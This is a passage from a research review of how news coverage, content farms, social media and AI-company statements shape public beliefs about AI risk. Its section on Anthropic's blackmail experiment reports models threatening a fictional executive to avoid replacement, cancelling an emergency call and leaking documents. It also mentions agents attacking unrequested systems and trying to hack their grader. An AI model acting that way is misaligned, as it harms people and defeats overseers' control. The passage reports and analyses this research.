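The same team, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), used the same database and dates to study six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, they sorted harms from 12,385 articles into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o matched the human sorting much better than in the earlier study. In the United States, 37 percent of the articles reporting harm covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31 percent covered misuse, and about 20 percent covered each of three other categories: discrimination and toxic content, misinformation, and AI system failures and safety. Misuse was the most common category in Britain, Australia, India and Israel, at 34 to 39 percent.

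This roughly matches public opinion, since more Americans fear people who use AI than AI that acts on its own. But the match doesn't prove that people learned this from the news, because editors also choose stories they expect their readers to care about.

Neither study shows how often journalists explain misalignment. In the 27-country study, misalignment shares a category with extinction and nuclear war. In the six-country study, the category for failures and safety includes both incompetent AI and dangerously capable AI. Left-leaning American outlets wrote more about incompetence, such as "crude guardrails" that users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about mass harm and extinction. A story about ChatGPT flattering its users could fit into several categories in either study, and the results would not show that it was about misalignment.

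The political differences in coverage don't match the later polls. Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. Yet in YouGov's American polls, it was liberals who became more worried about extinction between 2023 and 2026. If partisan news caused that change, the coverage must have shifted after October 2024, or something other than the number of articles must have mattered.

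Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets also meant different things by AI misuse. In right-leaning outlets, 43 percent of articles on AI harm covered misuse, including claims that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", though that percentage comes from fewer than 500 articles. In left-leaning outlets, 36 percent covered misuse, including warnings that AI could spread far-right conspiracy theories. Two people who tell a pollster that they fear the misuse of AI may therefore have read about nearly opposite dangers.

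### How negative is the coverage?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects. This comparison can show whether AI coverage as a whole is unusually gloomy, which studies that start with articles about harm can't do. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models rated each article's tone and wrote down its moral, the lesson a reader might draw from it.

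About 33 percent of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. The morals of the North American stories were more often about risk, greed and exploitation, and less often about progress and cooperation. But about 41 percent of the North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so North Americans seem to read a lot of bad news about AI because their news is negative in general.

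The articles on other subjects are an imperfect comparison because they are not a random sample of the news. They turned up in the same search, either because they mentioned AI in passing or because they contained a phrase such as "Air India". Piper and Pearman also found that North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and that this gap shrank to 5 points after they adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since the warning is part of what makes a cautionary article negative.

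People may also form quite different ideas of AI depending on whether they read the business or the political pages. North American articles that connected AI with politics, law, or media and entertainment tended to be negative, while those about healthcare, finance and computer chips were more positive.

Coverage of AI risk has changed more clearly in amount than in tone. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk made up 0.31 percent of *The Wall Street Journal* in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025, rising especially sharply after 2022. The count includes AI risks in general, not just catastrophic ones. Agenda-setting theory suggests that the increase alone could make AI risk seem more important to readers.

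None of these studies extends to September 2026, when warnings from AI company leaders were in the news. Extinction may well take up a larger share of coverage now than in 2024.

### Sources and tone

Newspapers described AI differently before ChatGPT. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for the benefits and drawbacks of AI it mentioned, whom it cited and whether it used the language of hype.

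Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the 208 articles and costs in 37 percent. *The Wall Street Journal* was the most positive, with benefits dominating in 58 percent of its articles, compared with 29 percent in *The Washington Post*. The most common complaint, in 53 percent of all articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Regular readers of these newspapers would mostly have learned to see AI as a useful but faulty product.

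The tone of the coverage varied greatly with who was cited. Vicsek and colleagues counted people as invested in an AI product if they had a stake in it, including university researchers developing it.

| People cited in the article | Number of articles | Costs dominate | Benefits dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
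| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Some developers probably talk journalists into positive stories, but the subject of a story also affects whom a journalist calls. A reporter writing about a new medical tool will phone its inventors, and one writing about a wrongful arrest will phone a lawyer or an activist. Positive and negative stories would therefore have different sources even if no source influenced the reporter.

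Journalists were also sometimes critical without citing critics. Of the articles that cited only invested people, 21 percent still focused mainly on drawbacks, usually because the journalists gave their own negative opinions. This was much more common in *The New York Times* (38 percent) than in *The Wall Street Journal* (7 percent).

### Do journalists spread panic or company optimism?

Critics accuse journalists of two opposite faults. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, describes a "tech panic cycle" in which alarmists exaggerate the dangers of a new technology, partly to attract funding. The panic fades as people get used to the technology, and the media lose interest but "rarely correct the record". Other critics say journalists repeat the promises of technology companies. Vicsek and colleagues cite earlier research which found that businesses strongly influenced English-language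 coverage of AI, and that critics thought this played down the risks.

Both could be true of different articles. The researcher Felix Simon told the Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of a new technology often starts with promises and then splits into two extremes.

Content studies give little evidence that news coverage of AI is alarmist, at least about extinction. Extinction was a rare subject before ChatGPT, and appeared in only about 7 percent of articles on AI harm afterwards. A Bar-Ilan University summary of research on ChatGPT coverage around the world calls journalists "apocalyptic" when they wrote about politics. But one of its examples, a report by the American broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT can confidently make things up, accurately described a malfunction.

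But counting articles may understate how much alarm readers notice. A front-page interview about human extinction counts the same as a business story that mentions the subject in one sentence near the end, though readers are more likely to remember the interview. João Magalhães and Rik Smit's *Less hype, more drama* examined coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three.

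The claim that news coverage repeats companies' optimism about AI has more support, but only in a mild form. In the year before ChatGPT, a quarter of the articles in the three American newspapers cited only people with a stake in the product, and most of those articles were positive. But the newspapers rarely made grand promises about AI, and those promises were usually limited to a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry. The newspapers more often described AI as falling short of expectations.

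Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers they studied tended to present AI's effects as unavoidable, even though nobody knew what those effects would be. Magalhães argues that this has served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. Even a quite frightening story could serve those interests, because someone who reads that AI is both dangerous and unstoppable may see little point in supporting a pause. The study did not test how readers reacted, however.

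It's less clear which criticism fits coverage since ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies that found journalists paid more attention to risks after the release, and another that found positive coverage still dominated. Many of these studies looked only at headlines or parts of articles.

### What headlines about catastrophe do to readers

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

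The experiments randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The fourth read no headlines. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

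Participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines on these ratings, in points.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
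| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The catastrophe headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect appeared in both experiments that measured it on the five-point scale, but it was small. If one participant in four had moved up by one point and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by 0.25.

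Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines even made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause such harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where participants' ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points. This result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the false alarms that testing many hypotheses tends to produce, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. The evidence is therefore against a large distraction effect, but less conclusively than the article's title suggests.

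The experiments also test only one version of the complaint, that headlines about extinction make readers worry less about problems such as biased hiring software. People can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a newspaper's front page and a parliament's timetable have limited space. Headlines about extinction could push biased hiring software off both, even if readers remained just as worried about it.

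In every group, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, since human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring decision. Perhaps they didn't really picture extinction, or had already rated immediate harms so highly that the ten-point scale left little room to rate anything higher. The ratings don't show how people thought a catastrophe would come about.

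### Does it matter if a story makes AI sound human?

Critics of AI journalism often argue that if a newspaper writes that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides", readers will imagine a mind with human abilities and motives. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages from published articles and had to pass a comprehension test. The humanlike version of one passage said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

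The researchers measured 13 opinions, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. They reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as probable with the effect as without it.

When the researchers combined the articles on chatbot models with those on recommendation systems, 12 of the 13 results favoured no effect from humanlike wording, and the other was inconclusive. For chatbot models alone, the result on losing control, which matters most here, was also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out an effect. It also tested only one reading session, not years of exposure to such language.

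Pauketat and colleagues did find that describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening. But their descriptions changed what the AI could do, while this experiment mostly changed the wording of the same facts. Readers may care more about a story's claims than its verbs.

The results for the "Doomsday" packet support this idea. The packet warned, for example, that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The 97 people who read it came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). They didn't change their minds about whether users or developers are responsible for harm, or about AI replacing human workers. The result on losing control was inconclusive.

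The fall in confidence in testing is less certain than the Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order. If the later questions were harder to answer positively, measured confidence would have fallen even if the packet had no effect. This matters less when comparing humanlike and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions. It doesn't affect the result on society, which came from a single question.

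The Doomsday readers also seemed to use more humanlike language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. The paper calls this evidence strong, but gives a Bayes factor of only 2.7, and elsewhere calls a factor of 2.9 weak. If the effect is real, frightening stories may encourage people to imagine AI as a humanlike mind even when the stories don't describe it as one.

### Dutch news readers in ChatGPT's first year

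In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) studied people's ordinary news reading rather than controlling what they read, as an experiment would. They asked whether ChatGPT had set off a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative debate that exaggerates a threat, and whether the news had caused it.

Researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT published by 11 Dutch news outlets from January to October 2023. A language model rated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. Meanwhile, the researchers repeatedly surveyed the same group of Dutch adults, getting usable answers from 1,212 people in early 2023 and 750 in the autumn.

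The researchers then estimated how much coverage each person had seen. They multiplied the number of days a week the person read an outlet by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the four weeks before the survey. Someone who read a newspaper five days a week while it published 12 such articles would score 60 for that newspaper. To measure exposure to positive or negative coverage, they also multiplied each outlet's score by the average tone of its articles and added up the results for all the outlets.

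People with more exposure learned about ChatGPT sooner. Among those who hadn't heard of it at the previous survey, the model predicted that 54 percent of people with fairly high exposure would have heard of it by the next one, compared with 45 percent of people with fairly low exposure. Overall, awareness rose from 56 to 88 percent.

But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The analysis allowed for each person's earlier opinion, which partly corrects for people choosing newspapers they already agree with. There was also no sign of a panic, as the overall tone of the coverage stayed about the same, the share of negative sentences fell, and people's views became slightly more positive.

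The exposure score is only an estimate, because someone can read a newspaper every day and skip every article about AI. This error makes real effects look smaller. The score was accurate enough to predict who had heard of ChatGPT, but the study could still have missed a weak effect on opinions, especially since the tone of the coverage changed so little. Dubèl and colleagues also point out that they couldn't test whether news drives a panic, because no panic occurred.

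The study's question was also narrower than the question of AI escaping human control. The model rated only sentences that named ChatGPT, so it would have skipped a paragraph about future AI systems wiping out humanity. Someone could also think ChatGPT is good for society and still fear later AI systems.

### Why the effect of one story may fade

The experiments found that reading about catastrophe changed people's answers, while the Dutch study found that the tone of everyday news did not. Timing may be one reason. People tend to base survey answers on whatever they have thought about recently, and participants in the experiments answered soon after reading. A month later, they will have had many other thoughts about AI, perhaps because a chatbot helped them with their taxes or a colleague lost a job.

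Everyday news is also much more mixed than the news in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, where all five headlines in the catastrophe group were about catastrophe. In the 27-country sample, only about one in 14 articles on AI harm mentioned existential risk, and the rest covered other harms.

Participants who have just read several pages about disaster can guess what the researchers are interested in, and some may answer accordingly without changing their beliefs. The part of the effect that comes from these answers would disappear as soon as the survey was over.

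Fear of extinction may also be especially hard to keep in mind. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine very fast growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. However, people can keep believing something without acting on it, as most of the voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely seemed to do.

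Some effects don't fade quickly. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, a film about a friendly robot still affected people's ideas two weeks later. Knowledge may also last longer than a mood, so someone who learns from an article that an AI system can resist being shut down may remember this long after they stop feeling alarmed. The Dutch study can't show how long such knowledge lasts, because it excluded anyone who said they knew about ChatGPT and later said they didn't.

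Repeated stories could also sustain a short-lived effect. Suppose one frightening story raises a reader's worry by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the effect fades each week (both numbers are invented). Four weeks after a single story, only a quarter of a point would remain. But if the reader saw a new story every week, worry would eventually stay between 4 and 8 points above its starting level, then fall once the stories stopped. Public concern could therefore rise and fall with the news even if no single article had a lasting effect. That would fit the fall in Americans' concern about extinction between April 2023 and late 2024, though so would other explanations, such as people getting used to chatbots.

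## What do content farms and social media feeds add?

Content farms and social media feeds spread a lot of cheap, machine-made material, but little of the material researchers have measured is about AI escaping human control. No study appears to have tested whether this material changes people's beliefs about misalignment. Better evidence exists of how such pages and posts distort individual findings, including those from a well-known experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

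### How a content farm earns money

A content farm publishes large amounts of cheap material and sells advertising space around it. Advertisers rarely choose the site, because automated systems place their ads regardless of its quality. In October 2025, a site called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship because of the halftime performer. Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor. The story carried ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies, according to NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

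By March 2026, NewsGuard had found 3,006 sites that look human-written but publish a substantial amount of AI-written material without disclosing it. The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Better detection may explain part of the growth, since NewsGuard now uses software that recognises AI writing. The company also sells its data to advertisers, so it has an interest in the problem seeming large. Some of the sites exist for propaganda, including 358 that NewsGuard linked to a pro-Russian influence operation.

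Video channels give a clearer idea of the income. The *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a video-editing company, estimates that the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, could earn about $4.25 million a year. The channel had 2.07 billion views, so that is about $2 per 1,000 views. The estimate is the midpoint of a range from the statistics website Social Blade, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

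Suppose a farm posts 300 videos a month, of which 297 get 1,000 views each and three get a million each (invented numbers). At $2 per 1,000 views, the 297 would bring in $594 and the three hits $6,000. If each video cost $1 to make, a single hit would pay for 2,000 videos. The owner therefore has good reason to try hundreds of titles without checking them.

Stories about AI suit content farms because they need no reporting. AI companies publish long, free accounts of their own experiments, which a chatbot can rewrite in seconds, and few readers will look up the original. An alarming title may also bring in far more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning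 AI could turn on humanity* (2026). This is one creator's account of one video, and Spartz doesn't run a content farm, but a farm's owner could easily learn the same lesson.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that YouTube updated its guidelines in July 2025 to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content". Digital Watch's *AI slop dominates YouTube recommendations for new users* reports that, in data from that October, Kapwing still found 278 channels made up entirely of low-quality AI video among 15,000 of the most popular. Together these channels had more than 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year. Payments from platforms also seem to matter outside YouTube. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* reports that European fact-checkers saw these payments as the main driver of a wave of fake, sexualised pictures of football fans during the 2026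 World Cup.

### What appears in people's feeds

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 short videos it received. AI had generated 104 of them, or 21 percent. This was one account in one session, and Kapwing couldn't tell whether YouTube's system favoured such videos or people were simply uploading so many. The popular channels it describes use AI to make videos of pets defeating wild animals or Jesus answering quiz questions. These videos aren't about AI, and a viewer learns little from them about how it could go wrong.

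The largest recent study of material about AI is Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, which used language models to sort about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026. Videos embracing AI outnumbered those opposing it by about three to one. The table shows the opposing videos' topics, weighted by views.

| Main subject of videos opposing AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
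| Lost jobs | 13% |
| General hatred of AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounted for about 2 percent of all views. That is close to its share of online news, where just under 3 percent of AI articles mentioned it. Scientific breakthroughs were also rare, making up 1 percent of the videos embracing AI, compared with 43 percent for memes and 25 percent for career and productivity advice, such as a video promising an "unfair" advantage in finding a job.

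Free Systems found the videos by searching for words linked to positive or negative views of AI, so different search words could have changed the ratio. It also counted AI-made memes as embracing AI, although someone can enjoy such a meme and still fear the technology. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives a different impression. It lists 23 YouTube videos about ethical and existential risks, including hostile AI and loss of control, but only six about privacy and three about inequality. However, the category of ethical and existential risks is very broad, and the researchers had selected the videos.

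Many of the most popular videos on existential risk were clips of well-known figures such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of their views. These videos repeated warnings that began outside social media, though some creators added their own ideas, such as that AI is "demonic".

A single post can also reach more people than thousands of ordinary videos. In September 2026, a warning by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares it with a nearly identical post from May 2024 by Jan Leike, who was resigning from OpenAI. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. The message alone can't explain such a large difference. Coxon's post and warnings from the leaders of AI companies all appeared shortly before Politico's poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, so the poll can't separate their effects.

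Popular posts may also escape scrutiny for longer. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied two Reddit forums about AI agents and timed the first comment in each thread that asked for or provided evidence. Among threads on r/moltbook that had such a comment, it came within an hour in 27 percent of the popular threads and 72 percent of the less popular ones. But a thread that attracts little interest may be over within an hour, so any request for evidence has to come early. "Popular" also meant a score of only six or more, so the study is weak evidence about posts with millions of views.

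None of these studies measured viewers' beliefs before and after watching. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), research on how people discuss AI at scale "remains relatively small". A project at UC Davis is analysing more than 50,000 YouTube videos, but its research questions concern what information is available, who counts as an expert, how experts explain AI and how users respond to them. The existing research therefore doesn't show whether these feeds change how people picture misalignment.

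### One safety experiment and its retellings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published in May with the model Claude Opus 4, introduced the blackmail experiment. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. In June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several AI companies, with an executive in place of the engineer.

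In the main version of the June test, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. When the researchers removed the conflict but kept the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 still attempted it in 86 runs, but GPT-4.1 almost never did. When they also removed the threat, no model attempted blackmail.

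These rates don't show how often AI would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately closed off other options, for example by implying that nobody could overrule the executive in time. They repeatedly revised the scenario to make harmful behaviour by two Claude models more likely, and put the important clues close together, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

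Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, so the result also shouldn't be dismissed as a performance on request. In a further test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated this was a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

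BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* covered the first version of the experiment in May 2025. In February 2026, a post on X presented a video of Anthropic's UK policy chief as breaking news, and NDTV (2026) quoted the post in full. The story appeared again in May 2026 in Daily AI Bites' *Claude Was Blackmailing Engineers to Avoid Being Shut Down* (2026), a page with several signs of careless machine writing, including lists with only one item and unrelated closing paragraphs about connecting AI to old office software. The site's second article on the subject reuses a stock phrase about translating Anthropic's statements "to plain English".

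| Version | The invented setting | How often it happened | The model's other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Explained | 96% for Claude Opus 4 in the main version, none without a threat or conflict | Explained that researchers had closed them off |
| BBC, May 2025 | Explained in the article, missing from the headline | "Often", without a number | Explained |
| X post quoted by NDTV, February 2026 | "In testing", with no mention of an invented company | Dropped | Dropped |
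| Daily AI Bites, May 2026 | "Test environments", with no mention of an invented company | "Worked 96% of the time" | Dropped |

The BBC's article was mostly careful, and reported that the model had a "strong preference" for ethical ways to avoid replacement, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it had more choices. But people who saw only the headline would have thought that AI resorts to blackmail whenever anyone tries to remove it. Fortune's headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, could make readers think that the engineer was real, although the summary at the top of the article called the test fictional (Nolan, 2025). These headlines matter because much of what people see about AI online is brief.

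The 96 percent figure measures attempts at blackmail, but Daily AI Bites presented it as a measure of successes, even though there was no real victim who could give in. The model learned of the replacement from the invented emails, but the page says engineers told Claude about it and asked for its cooperation.

The X post went further than blackmail. In the video, someone asks the policy chief whether Claude was ready to kill someone, and she says yes. NDTV's own article turned this into "planning the murder of an engineer". In the actual test, a fictional executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65 percent of runs, in a scenario Anthropic described as "extremely contrived".

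The X post and Daily AI Bites also left out the part of the research that best illustrates misalignment. In another scenario, the researchers guaranteed that the model would stay in place but had the company abandon the model's assigned goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor in at least some runs. Self-preservation can't explain this, because nothing threatened the model. Readers of the retellings would learn that AI fights to stay alive, as in *The Terminator*, but not that an ordinary instruction to pursue a goal could be enough to cause harm.

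Some of the drama came from the exercise itself rather than the retellings. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" and give the company something to describe to policymakers.

### Quieter errors and careful explainers

Machine-written pages also make mistakes that are much harder to notice. One automated summary of Allaham and colleagues' study of AI risk in the news gives a list of countries that doesn't match the six in the paper's abstract. Readers have no reason to doubt a plain list of countries, though they might distrust a page that says "Let the horror of that sink in".

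Some independent creators, however, explain the research more precisely than large news organisations do. When the system card came out, the software developer Simon Willison quoted its description of the blackmail test on a personal blog. The passage included the planted emails, the instruction to consider long-term consequences, and the finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when its replacement shared its values. The BBC had left out that number. In June, Willison posted about the larger study and pointed out that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models.

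Spartz is harder to classify. The word "murder" had some basis in a detail of Anthropic's paper, but a viewer who saw only the title would not know that the victim was invented. Other creators take money from campaign groups, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make them content farms. Willison's posts are easier to check than most because they quote the original at length, whereas the X post included only a short clip of someone talking about it.

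## How have AI companies shaped what people believe?

AI companies' warnings reached a large audience in September 2026, but polls give little sign that they changed many minds. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted to slow AI development. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 3 points higher than in August, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2023 polling, most Americans already said that AI could threaten civilisation.

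### How company messages reach the public

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay about the dangers of AI. Most people who heard about it probably did so through the news, since few people read essays that long. The news site Axios received the essay before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened with the essay's warning of "real danger" from superhuman intelligence. In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for an American AI watchdog and gave Axios an exclusive interview about it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Executives who work this way can choose when to speak and to which reporter, but they can't choose what the reporter quotes, so a memorable phrase helps. By Quartz's count, Amodei's essay used the image of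 a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times.

Companies also publish tests in which their own models behave badly, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment of 2025. Amodei's essay retold some of these results. In one test, according to Komosion, Anthropic's model Claude decided that it "must be a bad person" and then behaved destructively. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the essay's description of the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its models, which contains principles that the model "reads and keeps in mind" during training.

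This language makes it easy to picture a person with a conscience. One could describe the same results by saying which kinds of output became more probable, but that would be much less quotable. It isn't clear how much the wording matters. Humanlike wording made little detectable difference in the experiment with published articles, but a regular user may spend months using a product that has a person's name and calls itself "I".

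Employees can be more convincing than executives, especially when they give up their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These departures aren't always mainly about AI escaping human control. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter citing a "whole series of interconnected crises", including bioterrorism. Someone who saw only the Global News headline, *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, would probably have assumed the peril was AI.

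Other employees have spoken out and kept their jobs. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. The signers included people as senior as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

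According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but worried that it would have to cut corners in future.

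The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web points out that this was his personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers give much lower figures. But because Hubinger was responsible for the work, his warning was harder to dismiss as the complaint of an unhappy former employee.

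Amodei's call for a slower pace followed on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

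The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting progress. Someone who heard that AI companies wanted a slowdown could easily have thought they had promised much more.

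Two rivals agreed with Amodei the same day. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Day, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, 2026). By 13 September, Hassabis had also said that the "direction is correct", although the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Hassabis had already proposed a watchdog in July that would be able to coordinate a slowdown, and OpenAI had said days before Amodei's essay that it would support international rules on when development should slow or stop.

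ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The most widely quoted lines of Coxon's post describe how powerful AI will become and how worried its builders are, but they don't explain why an AI would turn on anyone. Amodei's essay comes closer to an explanation. It mentions that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded their performance, which is what one might expect of a model that pursues high scores. But far more people saw Coxon's post than are likely to have read Amodei's essay, which is nearly 4,000 words long. People who saw only the post could have supplied their own explanation, such as Skynet, a greedy company or anything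 else they already had in mind.

### Did the warnings change public opinion?

September 2026 looks like a good natural experiment, a before-and-after comparison around an event researchers did not control, because the warnings came suddenly and many people heard them. Lange (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Of the 1,277 American adults who responded, 69 percent had followed the calls for a slowdown and greater oversight, and 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36 percent in August.

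Two polls can differ by a few points because they reached different people. The standard error measures how far a random sample typically falls from the true figure. For the September result it is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the August poll was the same size, its standard error was about 1.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between the polls is about 1.9. A change is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least nearly twice its standard error, which here would be about 3.8 points, so a rise of 3 points is not statistically significant.

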